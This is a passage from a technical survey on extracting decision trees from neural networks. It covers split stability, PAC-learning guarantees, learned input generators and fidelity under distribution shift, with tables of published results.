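where z_p is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. With n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and p = 0.30, the new total is about 6,000. If the two tests are nearly tied and p = 0.45, it is about 104,000. To cover all the rival tests, Zhou and Hooker add up their values of p. They also cap the number of inputs at each node, since no sample could separate two tests that are exactly tied.

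Their input model adds noise to whole training examples, as in Hörmann and Leydold's method, but uses only the examples that reach the node. It occasionally moves a discrete feature to a neighbouring category, and it checks that the new example still belongs to the node. The method is weak at nodes with few examples, and the stability test cannot detect this because every new sample would consist of near copies of the same examples.

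Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, measured the effect of this procedure on eight data sets. For each, they trained a random forest and extracted 100 trees with up to 500,000 queries at each node. They then extracted another 100 from a fixed sample drawn at the root, nine times the size of the training data. All the trees had at most six levels.

| Data set | Different trees, fixed sample | Different trees, adaptive sample | Runs with the most common adaptive tree |
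|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Car evaluation | 70 | 41 | 13 |
| Climate model | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |

With the fixed sample, almost every run gave a different tree. The adaptive sample made the trees much more consistent, but Zhou and Hooker found that a single split could need over a million synthetic patients, while the depression data cover only 836 real ones. By that standard, the choice of test would often depend partly on chance with the 10,000 inputs per node in Craven's thesis.

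More stable trees were not more faithful to the forests. On held-out data, the adaptive trees, the fixed-sample trees and ordinary CART trees all agreed with the forests about equally often, on roughly 80% of inputs or more. In a simulation, raising the cap from 10,000 to a million queries per node produced the same tree structure in all 100 runs, but agreement with the forest stayed at about 95%. Apparently, many different trees could approximate the forest about equally well.

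This seems to conflict with Bastani and colleagues' consistent gains over CART, but the test sets may be too small to tell. The depression data has 336 held-out patients, so the standard error of an 80% agreement rate is 2.2 percentage points, and a gain of two or three points would be hard to detect.

Some differences between two trees matter more than others, so *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) separates two levels of stability: how consistently the extractor picks the same feature, and how much the threshold varies once it has picked that feature. A reader will hardly care whether a test is "age above 50" or "age above 51", but both of the earlier measures count these as different. The paper also shows that the best split, if unique, converges as the number of synthetic inputs grows.

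### What the tree converges to

Bastani and colleagues proved a similar result for whole trees. Let T* be the *exact greedy tree*, the one their algorithm would grow with unlimited queries. For any ε and δ above zero, if the number of queries n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the extracted tree gives the same answer as T* on a fraction of at least 1 − ε of inputs from the mixture.

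The theorem assumes that the density is continuous, bounded, and zero outside a finite region. Truncating the Gaussians would ensure the last of these. The theorem also assumes that no two tests or labels tie for best, because T* would otherwise not be well defined. For example, if a network outputs "yes" when at least two of three interchangeable features are high, all three are equally good first tests, and no number of queries would determine which to use.

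The theorem compares the extracted tree with T* instead of the network, so it does not guarantee fidelity. It also gives no formula for n. T* can be a poor copy of the network because its size is limited and each test is chosen without looking ahead. In the example that separated the two versions of ANN-DT, more queries would only make a greedy learner more certain to test the least important feature first. The theorem also covers only agreement on inputs drawn from the mixture. Agreement on real inputs can be lower by as much as the total variation distance between the mixture and the real input distribution.

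### Learning trees with guarantees

A guarantee of fidelity would have to come from a theory that compares the tree with the network itself. In his thesis, Craven considered *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An algorithm PAC learns a class of functions if, for every function f in the class, every distribution D over the inputs, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, it returns a function h such that

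Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D

with probability at least 1 − δ. It does so efficiently if its running time is polynomial in the number of features, the size of f, 1/ε and 1/δ. When f is a network and h is the extracted description, 1 − ε is the fidelity.

The definition uses the same distribution D for learning and for measuring the error, so the guarantee does not apply when sampling from a mixture, just as it does not apply when sampling from TREPAN's input model.

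Trees are hard to learn even with samples from the right distribution, but Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler showed in 1989 that trees of a fixed *rank* are efficiently learnable when all features are yes-or-no. A leaf has rank 0. If a node's two subtrees have equal rank, the node's rank is one higher; otherwise it is the larger of the two subtree ranks. A single chain of tests has rank 1 regardless of length, while a full tree with five levels of tests has rank 5.

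The running time is exponential in the rank, and nobody knows in advance what rank a network requires. The resulting tree may also be too large to read. Koch and colleagues point out that for a target with s leaves and n features, the algorithm's tree can grow to roughly n^(log s). For 100 features and 32 leaves, that is 100⁵, or ten billion.

When Craven wrote, nobody had found an efficient algorithm for learning decision trees in general from random examples, and there is now strong evidence that none exists. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn them if learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers commonly assume. Learning with errors is the problem of telling slightly wrong linear equations from random ones, and much of modern encryption relies on its difficulty. The proof covers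 trees with no more leaves than features, and it applies even to learners that may return something other than a tree.

Nader Bshouty proved in 1993 that an algorithm can efficiently learn trees over yes-or-no features if it can make both membership queries and *equivalence queries*. An equivalence query submits a complete hypothesis, and the oracle either confirms it or returns an input on which it is wrong. A network cannot answer such a query directly, but Angluin had already shown that testing the hypothesis on random inputs can replace it. If the hypothesis and the network agree on enough of these inputs, any remaining disagreement is probably rare, by the same reasoning as in TREPAN's purity check.

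Together, these results show that, under Vardi's assumption, some trees can be learned efficiently with queries but not from random examples alone. This is a theoretical reason to query the network instead of only relabelling the training data. Membership queries can use any inputs, but real data are still needed to check the hypothesis, because the random inputs for that check must come from D.

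Craven saw several obstacles to using Bshouty's algorithm for extraction. It returns a circuit with three layers of ANDs and ORs, which may not be readable. Its running time depends on the size of the smallest tree that matches the network exactly, even if a much smaller tree would come close. For the unit from the 1994 method that turns on only when more than half of 20 conditions are true, an exact tree of single-feature tests must have at least 167,960 "yes" leaves, because no two inputs with exactly 11 true conditions can share a leaf.

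The algorithm is also limited to discrete features. *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (2026) covers numerical ones. Its algorithm needs at most 2^O(k) · (d + log n) queries to learn how a tree with k leaves labels n points with d features, so doubling the number of points adds very few queries. But the theorem assumes as many classes as leaves, and a tree for heart disease has only two classes.

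Craven thought that *agnostic* PAC learning described the task better, because a network rarely computes the same function as a small tree. Agnostic learning only requires the learner to find a tree whose error is within ε of that of the best tree of the permitted size. The algorithm by Peter Auer and colleagues meets this standard but is practical only for shallow trees. Allowing somewhat larger trees does not make the search easy, since *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends Koch and colleagues' hardness result to trees larger than necessary by any constant factor.

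The most relevant guarantee for greedy extractors like TREPAN comes from *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), which analysed an algorithm that repeatedly splits the leaf with the highest product of reach and *influence*. A feature's influence is the probability that the model's output changes when the feature gets a new random value. An extractor can estimate it with pairs of queries. Influence can detect features that matter only in combination, as the significance analysis in ANN-DT(s) does.

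Moakhar and colleagues proved that if a tree with maximum depth D and average depth Δ computes the function exactly, the greedy tree reaches an error of ε with at most

max[(eΔ/(εD))^(ΔD), e^(ΔD)]

leaves. This describes how the size grows, but the numbers are far too large to be useful for readable trees. For a full tree with two levels of tests and an error of 5%, the bound is (e/0.05)⁴, or nearly nine million leaves, although four would be enough.

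The theorem covers independent yes-or-no features, which is how TREPAN's global model generates them, but not a mixture with several components. It therefore guarantees fidelity only on inputs from the simpler model, which may look least like the real data.

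## Learned generators and queries without an input model, 2017 to 2026

A mixture of Gaussians can need a separate component for every combination of values that occurs in the data. Neural networks that generate data can represent dependencies between values more compactly. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, suggested using such networks to generate training inputs for trees when no real unlabelled inputs are available.

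Frosst and Hinton did not test the suggestion. They trained trees on the original inputs, with labels that combined the true classes and a network's predicted probabilities. On images of handwritten digits, this raised the tree's accuracy from 94.45% to 96.76%, against 99.21% for the network. Accuracy rose from 78.63% to 80.60% on positions from the game Connect Four, and from 78.0% to 81.0% on a letter-recognition task. These gains came from the labels alone, and Frosst and Hinton did not report fidelity. Their trees are harder to read than TREPAN's because each node computes a weighted sum of all the features, which gives the probability of taking the right-hand branch.

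*Interpreting decision boundaries of deep neural networks* (Wessels, 2019), a master's thesis at Stellenbosch University, took up the suggestion by using variational autoencoders to generate inputs, which the network then labelled. The stated aim was to improve the tree's accuracy rather than its fidelity to the network.

### How a generator learns from a table

A variational autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a row of the table into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder turns a code back into a row. Training repeats four steps:

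1. The encoder maps a training row x to a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code.
2. The program draws a code z from these Gaussians.
3. The decoder maps z to a probability distribution for each feature.
4. The program adjusts both networks to reduce −log p(x | z) + Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), where the sum runs over the numbers in the code.

The first term is large when the decoder gives the original row a low probability. The second is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, so it keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. To generate a new row, the program draws a code from that distribution and decodes it.

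The decoder generates all the features of a row from the same code, so the features can depend on each other. In the invented clinic, one region of codes might represent men and another pregnant women. But if the decoder draws each feature separately from the code, a code on the border between the two regions could still produce a pregnant man.

A generative adversarial network also has two parts, a generator that turns random numbers into rows and a discriminator that classifies rows as real or generated. Training alternates between making the discriminator more accurate and making the generator's rows harder to detect. A known weakness is that the generator may produce only some of the kinds of row in the data, and a tree extractor using it would then never query the rest.

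A diffusion model is trained by adding more and more noise to the training rows and having a network estimate what was added. To generate a row, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Language models can also generate rows, one feature at a time, if each row is written as text. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) notes that TabPFN, a model trained in advance on a large collection of synthetic data sets, can generate rows for a new table without further training. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a proprietary engine that converts a later version of TabPFN into a small network or an ensemble of trees. The engine is meant for fast prediction, and people cannot read an ensemble as they would a single tree.

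A discriminator can also be used to check any generator. Suppose a classifier separates equal numbers of real and generated rows with accuracy a. If A is the set of rows it classifies as real, P the real distribution and Q the generator's, then a = ½[P(A) + 1 − Q(A)], so P(A) − Q(A) = 2a − 1. The total variation distance between P and Q is therefore at least 2a − 1. For example, an accuracy of 90% implies a distance of at least 0.8. Accuracy no better than chance doesn't show that the distributions are the same, since a better classifier might still find a difference.

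### Restricting a generator to one node

To sample as TREPAN does, an extractor needs inputs that reach a particular node. With an autoencoder or an adversarial network, the codes or random numbers that produce such inputs can form an irregular region, so there is no simple formula for drawing from it. The extractor can always use rejection sampling, which generates inputs and discards those that don't reach the node. If 0.1% of generated inputs reach the node, collecting 10,000 of them takes ten million draws. That is feasible with a small decoder, but a diffusion model that takes 1,000 steps per row would have to run its network ten billion times.

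When a generator produces one feature after another, the program can limit each feature to the permitted range as it goes, but this can distort the distribution. Suppose a feature a is "yes" half the time, and b is "yes" in 90% of rows where a is "yes" and 10% of the others. If the node requires b to be "yes", then a should be "yes" in 90% of the inputs there. But a generator that draws a first and then forces b to be "yes" would make a "yes" only 50% of the time. Keeping each draw of a with a probability equal to the chance that b will then be "yes" gives the correct 90%, but this requires more draws.

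A third method, Gibbs sampling, starts from an existing row and redraws one feature at a time from that feature's distribution given all the others. Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation*, trained a single network to estimate all these distributions, each as a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. They generated all their inputs before training the imitating model and did not restrict the sampler to nodes. One could restrict it to a node by starting from a training example that reaches the node and truncating each distribution to the permitted range, much as Bastani and colleagues truncated theirs.

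The sampler preserves strict dependencies between features, but this may keep it from producing new examples. If two features are always equal, redrawing either one given the other returns the same value, so the sampler would never break the equality, but it would also never change a pair from "yes" to "no". If eight patients reached a node and all the features came in such pairs, the sampler would only copy those eight patients.

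### Adversarial networks against simpler methods

Generating inputs can help even when training data are not scarce. *Teacher-Student Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which replaces a large random forest with a single tree or a small forest, found that using the training data alone gave suboptimal results. One cause was that the large model had overfitted and was unrealistically confident on its own training data. In the extreme case, where a model reproduces every training label, relabelling the training data changes nothing, and the tree learns nothing about how the model treats new inputs. The paper proposed adding inputs produced by a generative adversarial network.

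Fakoor and colleagues showed what this remedy can cost. Let p be the real distribution, q the generator's, and m the number of generated inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average disagreement between the copy and the original model on real inputs is at most

disagreement on the generated inputs + √((V − ln δ)/m) + ‖p − q‖₁

where V measures how flexible the copying model is. If disagreement means giving different classes, the quantity on the left is 1 − fidelity. The square root shrinks with more inputs, but the last term does not. It equals twice the total variation distance, although the argument given earlier for TREPAN's input model shows that the distance itself would be enough.

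Suppose V − ln δ is 5. The square root is 0.135 with 273 real patients and no generator, and 0.043 with 2,730 generated patients. Under the bound, the generator is therefore worth using only if its distance from the real distribution is below 0.092. At such a distance, no classifier could separate equal numbers of real and generated patients with more than 54.6% accuracy. Fakoor and colleagues tried such a classifier on three data sets, and its accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%.

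They compared several sources of inputs on 30 data sets. The original model was a large ensemble, and the copies were networks, random forests and two kinds of boosted trees. For each data set, they selected the best copy on validation data and tested it on real data. Each generator added ten times as many inputs as there were training examples, up to a million. The table shows the percentage of variation explained for regression tasks and the accuracy for the others.

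| Training data for the copy | Regression | Two classes | More than two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data and labels | 88.63 | 82.85 | 80.80 |
| Original data, ensemble's labels | 88.49 | 83.89 | 81.39 |
| Plus adversarial network's inputs | 88.65 | 83.17 | 82.26 |
| Plus inputs made by swapping values between similar examples | 88.88 | 83.72 | 82.80 |
| Plus Gibbs samples, one round | 89.35 | 84.21 | 82.88 |
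| Plus Gibbs samples, ten rounds | 89.09 | 83.74 | 82.64 |
| *The ensemble itself* | *90.10* | *84.40* | *83.84* |

On tasks with two classes, adding inputs generated by the adversarial network gave worse results than relabelling the original data. The simpler swapping method beat the adversarial network in all three groups of tasks. Gibbs sampling worked best after one round, which redraws each feature once, probably because the rows are still close to real ones at that point.

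The comparison with relabelling is imperfect because the labels also differed. When Fakoor and colleagues added generated inputs, they kept the true labels on the original examples, while the relabelled data had a blend of true labels and the ensemble's predictions. They also measured accuracy instead of fidelity, and none of the copies was a single readable tree, so the results are only indirect evidence about tree extraction.

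### Generators on small tables

Later generators have not clearly solved the problem of small data sets. Shrivastava (2026), in *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, compared an adversarial network, a variational autoencoder and a diffusion model with four simple methods. He trained classifiers on the synthetic rows and tested them on real ones, using eight data sets cut to sizes between 200 and 20,000 rows. In 23 of the 24 pairings of a data set with a neural generator, the generator never beat the best simple method by more than the variation between random seeds. In the remaining pairing, it did so at only one size.

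He also tested four data sets that are small to begin with, including the Cleveland heart data, which has 181 patients for training. The scores below are the probability that a classifier ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Source of training rows | Score on real heart patients |
|---|---|
| Real patients | 0.929 |
| Diffusion model | 0.922 |
| Interpolation, ignoring the class | 0.921 |
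| Interpolation within each class | 0.903 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.902 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.844 |
| Adversarial network | 0.589 |
| Each column drawn independently | 0.547 |

A Gaussian copula keeps each feature's own distribution and links the features through correlations. The scores of the diffusion model and the better interpolation method are too close to rank, since they varied by about 0.02 between seeds.

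The bottom row is not evidence against TREPAN's input model, because Shrivastava's generators produced the class along with the features, and drawing every column independently destroyed the link between them. In tree extraction, the network labels each input after the features have been drawn, which preserves the link. The scores suggest that someone with data on 273 heart patients should hesitate to use an adversarial network, and that interpolation, which ANN-DT used in 1999, is still competitive.

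Real unlabelled inputs avoid the problem of an inaccurate generator. Biehler, Guermazi and Starck (2022), in *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context*, simulated this case with 241,600 measurements of how long a graphics processor takes to multiply matrices. They kept the true times for only 2% of the rows, used 3,866 of these to train a network, and had it label the other 98%. They then added some of the newly labelled rows to the training data of a CART tree with seven levels:

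| Share of newly labelled rows added | Tree's mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 24.73 |
| 2% | 13.66 |
| 5% | 10.26 |
| 10% | 11.40 |

Adding 5%, or 11,838 rows, cut the error by more than half. The slight rise afterwards cannot come from unrealistic inputs, because every input was real. It may be chance, or the network's mistakes may have had more effect as its labels grew from 75% to 86% of the training data. In the second case, fidelity to the network might have kept rising, but Biehler and colleagues measured only the error against the true times.

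They also used the method to predict how much of a loan a bank loses when a customer defaults. The unlabelled rows came from 5.8 million contracts whose holders had not defaulted. Adding them left the tree's mean squared error about the same. These inputs were real too, but they came from a different population than the one the bank would use the tree on.

### Trees from language models

Some tasks need no learned generator, because the researcher can define the input distribution. Ozaki and colleagues defined it with a sentence template when they used TREPAC to extract trees from four language models, two versions each of BERT and RoBERTa. The template combined five birth periods, nine locations and eight occupations into 360 sentences. The tree received each sentence as 22 yes-or-no features, one per value, and the language model's choice of pronoun was the label.

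To calculate how many sentences they needed, Ozaki and colleagues proved that a sample of

m ≥ (1/ε) · [ln(|H|(k + 1)ε^(1−k)/δ) + k] + k

is enough, provided m is also at least k/ε. Here |H| is the number of possible trees, k the number of sampled inputs on which the tree may disagree with the model, 1 − ε the guaranteed fidelity and 1 − δ the confidence. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, this gives:

| Internal nodes | No disagreements | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 15 |
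|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 124 | 204 | 277 | 349 |
| 6 | 201 | 280 | 353 | 425 |
| 10 | 257 | 336 | 409 | 481 |
| 18 | 321 | 401 | 474 | 546 |

Six of the 16 samples are larger than the complete set of sentences.

The guarantee works by ruling out trees that often disagree with the model. If a tree disagrees with the model on 20% of sentences, the chance that it disagrees on at most ten of 277 random sentences is about 10⁻¹⁵. Ozaki and colleagues put the number of trees with three internal nodes at 3²², or about 31 billion, so the chance that any such tree would disagree that rarely is at most about 0.003%. A sample of 277 is therefore more than enough.

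Their count of possible trees is less reliable for larger trees. They use n²² for trees with n internal nodes, which gives 4 × 10²⁷ for n = 18. But there are about 4.8 × 10⁸ ways to arrange 18 internal nodes, and each node can test any of 22 features, which makes 7 × 10³² trees. With that number, the formula requires 382 sentences instead of 321 when no disagreements are allowed. Many of these trees compute the same function, so 321 may still be enough, but the n²² count does not prove it.

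The guarantee would not apply to sentences with different wording, or even to the same 360 sentences if some became much more common. Ozaki and colleagues reported that disagreement on the training sentences stayed below 20% for all four models, but they did not measure fidelity on a separate sample. The most frequent rule in the extracted trees linked nurses with "she".

### Finding boundaries without an input model

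A learner can also ignore how inputs are distributed and search directly for the places where the model's answer changes. Suppose one feature runs from 0 to 1 and the answer changes at a single threshold. By repeatedly querying the midpoint of the interval that contains the threshold, the learner locates it to within 0.001 in ten queries. With random inputs, it would need on the order of a thousand. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, describe attacks on commercial models as this kind of learning. They point out that error on the data distribution is not an appropriate measure when the queries do not follow it, and that researchers often use others, such as error on uniformly random inputs.

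Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, showed that a learner can recover some models exactly. Their Tree Reconstruction Attack needs an oracle that, besides labeling an input, returns the nearest input in a given region that gets a different class, or reports that there is none. Such an input is called a counterfactual explanation, and a lender might provide one to tell a rejected applicant what to change. If there is none, the whole region has one class, so the oracle also answers the subset queries of Craven and Shavlik's 1994 method.

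The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a box that covers the whole input space.
2. Get the model's class at the centre of the box.
3. Ask the oracle for the nearest input in the box with a different class.
4. If there is one, split the box at each feature value that differs from the centre's. If there is none, make the box a leaf.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each new box until only leaves remain.

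In their example, both features run from 0 to 1. The first centre is (0.5, 0.5), and the oracle returns (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature has changed, so the algorithm splits the square at x₂ = 0.4. In the upper part, the centre is (0.5, 0.7), and the next split is at x₁ = 0.7.

This works because the boundaries of a decision tree, or of an ensemble of trees, are axis-parallel, meaning that each lies at a fixed threshold of one feature. The nearest input with a different class changes only the features whose thresholds it has to cross, and only as far as those thresholds. The algorithm therefore always splits at one of the model's real thresholds. There are finitely many of these, so it must finish, and its tree then agrees with the model on every input, giving 100% fidelity even on shifted data.

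The number of queries can still be large. If feature i has sᵢ thresholds, these divide the space into at most Πᵢ (sᵢ + 1) cells, and the algorithm needs up to 2 · Πᵢ (sᵢ + 1) − 1 queries. For five features with four thresholds each, this is 6,249. Khouna and colleagues calculated that a learner that already knew the model would need only 41 queries to confirm it. They also proved that no algorithm that divides the space this way can guarantee a better ratio between these two numbers.

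In their experiments, the attack recovered decision trees with orders of magnitude fewer queries than the earlier exact method, which needs to know the leaf that each input reaches. It also recovered random forests, to which the earlier method does not apply. When they stopped the attack early, they measured fidelity mainly on 3,000 uniformly random inputs, so those partial results may not hold for real inputs. Their oracle was an optimisation program with a full description of the model, so the query count leaves out much of the computation.

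### Why exact recovery fails for networks

A network's boundaries generally combine several features. Suppose a network with two features between 0 and 1 outputs "yes" when x₁ + x₂ > 1. The nearest inputs with a different class lie just beyond the centre, (0.5, 0.5), so the algorithm splits both features at about 0.5, although the network has no threshold there for either feature. Two of the four resulting boxes contain only one class, but the boundary still crosses the other two diagonally, as it crossed the original square.

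Each further round repeats this on a smaller scale. After k rounds, the diagonal crosses 2ᵏ boxes, which together cover 1/2ᵏ of the square. Seven rounds leave less than 1% of the square undecided, but the tree then has 382 leaves, and no number of rounds would complete it. With 13 features, a similar boundary would cross roughly 2⁸⁴ boxes of the same width, or about 2 × 10²⁵. Thrun's rules for the robot arm ran into the same difficulty. The oracle is also much harder to build for a network, because reporting that a region contains only one class requires a proof.

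A tree can match a network exactly if its tests can use weighted sums. Many modern networks use hidden units that output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs. A tree can test these units one by one, and once it has determined which ones output zero, the rest of the network is a single linear formula. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) uses this approach to convert the network itself. But with enough features, 20 hidden units can have over a million on-off patterns, and each test may involve every feature.

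*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for extracting a small decision tree from a network that implicitly computes one. The algorithm avoids Koch and colleagues' hardness result by using the values inside the network, on the assumption that they represent the tree's intermediate steps in a simple linear form.

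## Fidelity on shifted data

TREPAN's trees match their networks only approximately, so their fidelity can change when the input distribution changes. Nearly all the experiments described so far measured fidelity on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

### Three separate claims

Synthetic inputs might raise fidelity on held-out data from the same source, on shifted data, or across the whole input space. Each claim needs different test inputs:

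| Claimed gain in fidelity | Test inputs |
|---|---|
| On held-out data from the same source | Examples kept out of training and extraction |
| On shifted data | Examples from another place, period or population |
| Across the whole input space | Uniformly random inputs |

Each test also needs a comparison tree of the same size, grown without synthetic inputs. The tests don't need true class labels, so a second hospital could measure a tree's fidelity on its own patients before anyone had diagnosed them.

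High fidelity on the training data does not guarantee high fidelity on shifted data. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) describes a network that outputs "yes" when the feature x₂ is at least zero, and a copy that tests x₁ instead. The two features are perfectly correlated in the training data, so the copy's fidelity on that data is 100%. If a shift makes the features independent, and each is positive half the time, fidelity falls to 50%.

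A tree's fidelity across the whole input space guarantees little about its fidelity on real inputs unless it is extremely high. If no input is more than w times as likely under one distribution as under another, the tree's rate of disagreement with the network is at most w times as high under the first. Suppose patients are spread evenly over half the range of each of 13 features. They occupy 1/2¹³ of the space, so w is 8,192 relative to uniform sampling. To guarantee 95% fidelity on these patients from the uniform figure alone, the tree could disagree with the network on no more than about 0.0006% of uniformly random inputs.

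### How a shift acts on a tree

A tree's fidelity is the average of its leaves' fidelities, weighted by reach:

fidelity = Σᵢ rᵢ · fᵢ

where rᵢ is the reach of leaf i and fᵢ is the fidelity on inputs that arrive there. Suppose a tree has two leaves, one with a reach of 0.9 and a fidelity of 98%, the other with a reach of 0.1 and a fidelity of 60%. Overall fidelity is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 94.2%. If a shift sends half of the inputs to each leaf, it drops to 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 79%, although neither leaf has become less faithful. A shift towards the better leaf would raise it.

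This calculation assumes that fidelity within each leaf stays fixed, which is true if the shift changes only how many inputs reach each leaf and not what those inputs are like. Suppose, though, that the disagreements in the better leaf all concern patients over 80, who make up 2% of it. If their share of the leaf rises to 30%, its fidelity falls to 70%, and the tree's fidelity falls to 65% instead of 79%. The assumption also fails in the example with correlated features. Half of the inputs reach each leaf before and after the shift, so the calculation predicts no change, yet fidelity in both leaves falls from 100% to 50%.

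In *ShapShift*, Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption about a network's average output. They compared two groups of inputs and used a surrogate tree to split the difference in average output into two parts, one due to changes in the share of inputs reaching each leaf and the other due to changes in the average output within each leaf. One network predicted diabetes, and its average output was 0.083 higher for people with a high family-history risk than for those with a low one. With an ordinary ten-leaf surrogate, changes within leaves accounted for 73% of this difference. When they chose the tree's tests to keep each leaf's average output similar in both groups, the figure fell to 8.1%. Across 250 shifts between US states and years, changes within leaves accounted for less than 6% on average in trees grown this way.

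These percentages do not measure fidelity, because an average output can change without affecting whether the tree and the network agree. They do suggest that the fixed-leaf assumption is risky for an ordinary surrogate. The remedy also requires inputs from both groups, and anyone who has those can measure fidelity on the new group directly.

The direction of a shift also affects fidelity. In a further experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices and fitted a linear surrogate to it, using only areas in the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 both on held-out data from that range and in the richest tenth of areas, but only 0.289 in the poorest tenth. Part of that drop may reflect less variation in the network's outputs there, since R² measures error relative to variation. In the richest areas, the surrogate predicted prices more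 accurately than the network did, even though its fidelity to the network was no higher than in the middle range.

### What the input model leaves out

TREPAN estimates its input model from the training data, so inputs that are rare there are also rare among the queries. It also chooses which node to expand by multiplying each node's reach by its infidelity (1 − fidelity), so it can pass over an unfaithful node that few inputs reach. Suppose one node has a reach of 0.002 and a fidelity of 60%, and another has a reach of 0.4 and a fidelity of 99.5%. Their priorities are 0.002 × 0.40 = 0.0008 and 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.002, so TREPAN expands the second node first. If a shift then raised the first node's reach to 0.2 and its fidelity stayed at 60%, disagreements there would take 8 percentage points off the tree's fidelity.

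TREPAN's queries never contain a discrete value that is absent from the training data, and almost never contain a continuous value far outside the observed range. Mixtures and learned generators have the same limitation because they also imitate the training data.

Drawing each feature separately could, however, protect TREPAN's trees against a shift that breaks a correlation between features. For example, with 273 training examples and 9,727 synthetic inputs at the root, a test of x₂ matches the network that tests x₂ on all 10,000. A test of x₁ matches it on the training examples but on only half of the synthetic inputs, about 51% of the total, so TREPAN would choose x₂. Without synthetic inputs, or with an input model that reproduced the correlation exactly, the two tests would tie.

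The unrealistic combinations that Craven blamed for the low fidelity on his telephone data would thus help TREPAN find the feature the network really uses. He measured fidelity only on telephone cases from the original source, so his results do not show whether the queries would have helped after a shift.

Bastani and colleagues found correlated features of this kind in their cart-pole controller. The simulation always started from a similar position, so the cart's position and velocity were highly correlated, and the researchers suspected that the controller could use the two interchangeably. They warned that the controller might not work well from a different starting position. Similarly, a tree that tested velocity where the controller used position could copy the controller well until the starting position changed.

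### Wider coverage in a small tree

Uniform sampling reaches the rare regions, but a small tree has to give up something elsewhere. In the earlier example, the tree had room for one more test, which could remove disagreements on 10% of the inputs in a crowded tenth of the feature space or on 40% of those outside it. If a share s of patients lies outside the crowded region, the gain in fidelity is 10(1 − s) points for a test inside and 40s points for a test outside:

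| Patients outside the crowded region | Gain from a test inside | Gain from a test outside |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no shift) | 9.5 points | 2 points |
| 20% | 8 points | 8 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 20 points |
| 90% (uniform) | 1 point | 36 points |

A fairly small share of uniform queries is enough to change which test the extractor chooses. If a share u of the queries is uniform and the rest follow the original patients, a fraction 0.05 + 0.85u of all queries falls outside the crowded region. This exceeds the 20% needed to change the choice once u is above about 18%. The tree would then lose 7.5 points of fidelity on unshifted patients but gain 15 points if half of the patients came from outside the region. If these were the only two possibilities, the change would raise expected fidelity when the shift had more than a one-in-three chance. A tree with room for both tests would avoid this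 trade-off.

A milder option is to keep TREPAN's input model but widen its bell curves. This would produce more values beyond the observed range, but also more impossible ones, such as negative cholesterol levels. Uniform sampling considerably lowered fidelity in three of Craven's six tasks, but he tested it only on data from the original source, where wider coverage is least useful.

Even without a shift, the test distribution is not always the best one to train a tree on. Ghose and Ravindran (2019), in *Interpretability with Accurate Small Models*, searched for the training distribution that gives the most accurate model of a fixed size on ordinary validation data. In their illustration, a CART tree with five levels reached an F₁ score of 63.58% when trained on the original distribution and 71.87% when trained on one that put more weight away from the edges of the input space. They suggest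 that looking only one test ahead, as CART does, harms small trees most, and that a different training distribution can lead CART to choose better tests. The improvement shrank as the models grew. A follow-up, *Learning Interpretable Models Using Uncertainty Oracles* (2019), used a second model to guide the choice of training data and again found most of the improvement in small models.

Both papers measured accuracy on unshifted data, but their results complicate any comparison of sampling methods. If a tree grown from broader queries did better on shifted data, the reason might be that the queries led the greedy search to better tests, not that they covered the new inputs.

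### The elevator test

Craven measured a TREPAN tree on shifted data in one experiment, which used a simulated ten-storey building with four elevators. Robert Crites and Andrew Barto had trained a network to decide whether a car should stop or continue, using 60,000 simulated hours of downward traffic. Craven ran the network for another 30 hours with the same kind of traffic and gave TREPAN the resulting 16,623 pairs of states and actions. He then tested the tree on three new runs of 30 hours each:

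| Traffic in the test | Relation to the extraction data | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Down only | Same | 89.4% |
| Down and up | Shifted | 90.8% |
| Down and twice as much up | Shifted further | 91.9% |

The tree had only four internal nodes, and its fidelity rose slightly as the traffic changed. Craven found that the tree and the network disagreed mostly where the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally. The new traffic may have produced fewer of these close decisions. The network may also have chosen one action more often, which would make it easier to imitate, but Craven does not report how often it chose each action.

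Craven did not extract a tree without queries for comparison, so the experiment provides little evidence about their effect. The queries also had a limited role because TREPAN, as in the protein-coding task, had about 15,000 real training examples and therefore generated none at the root.

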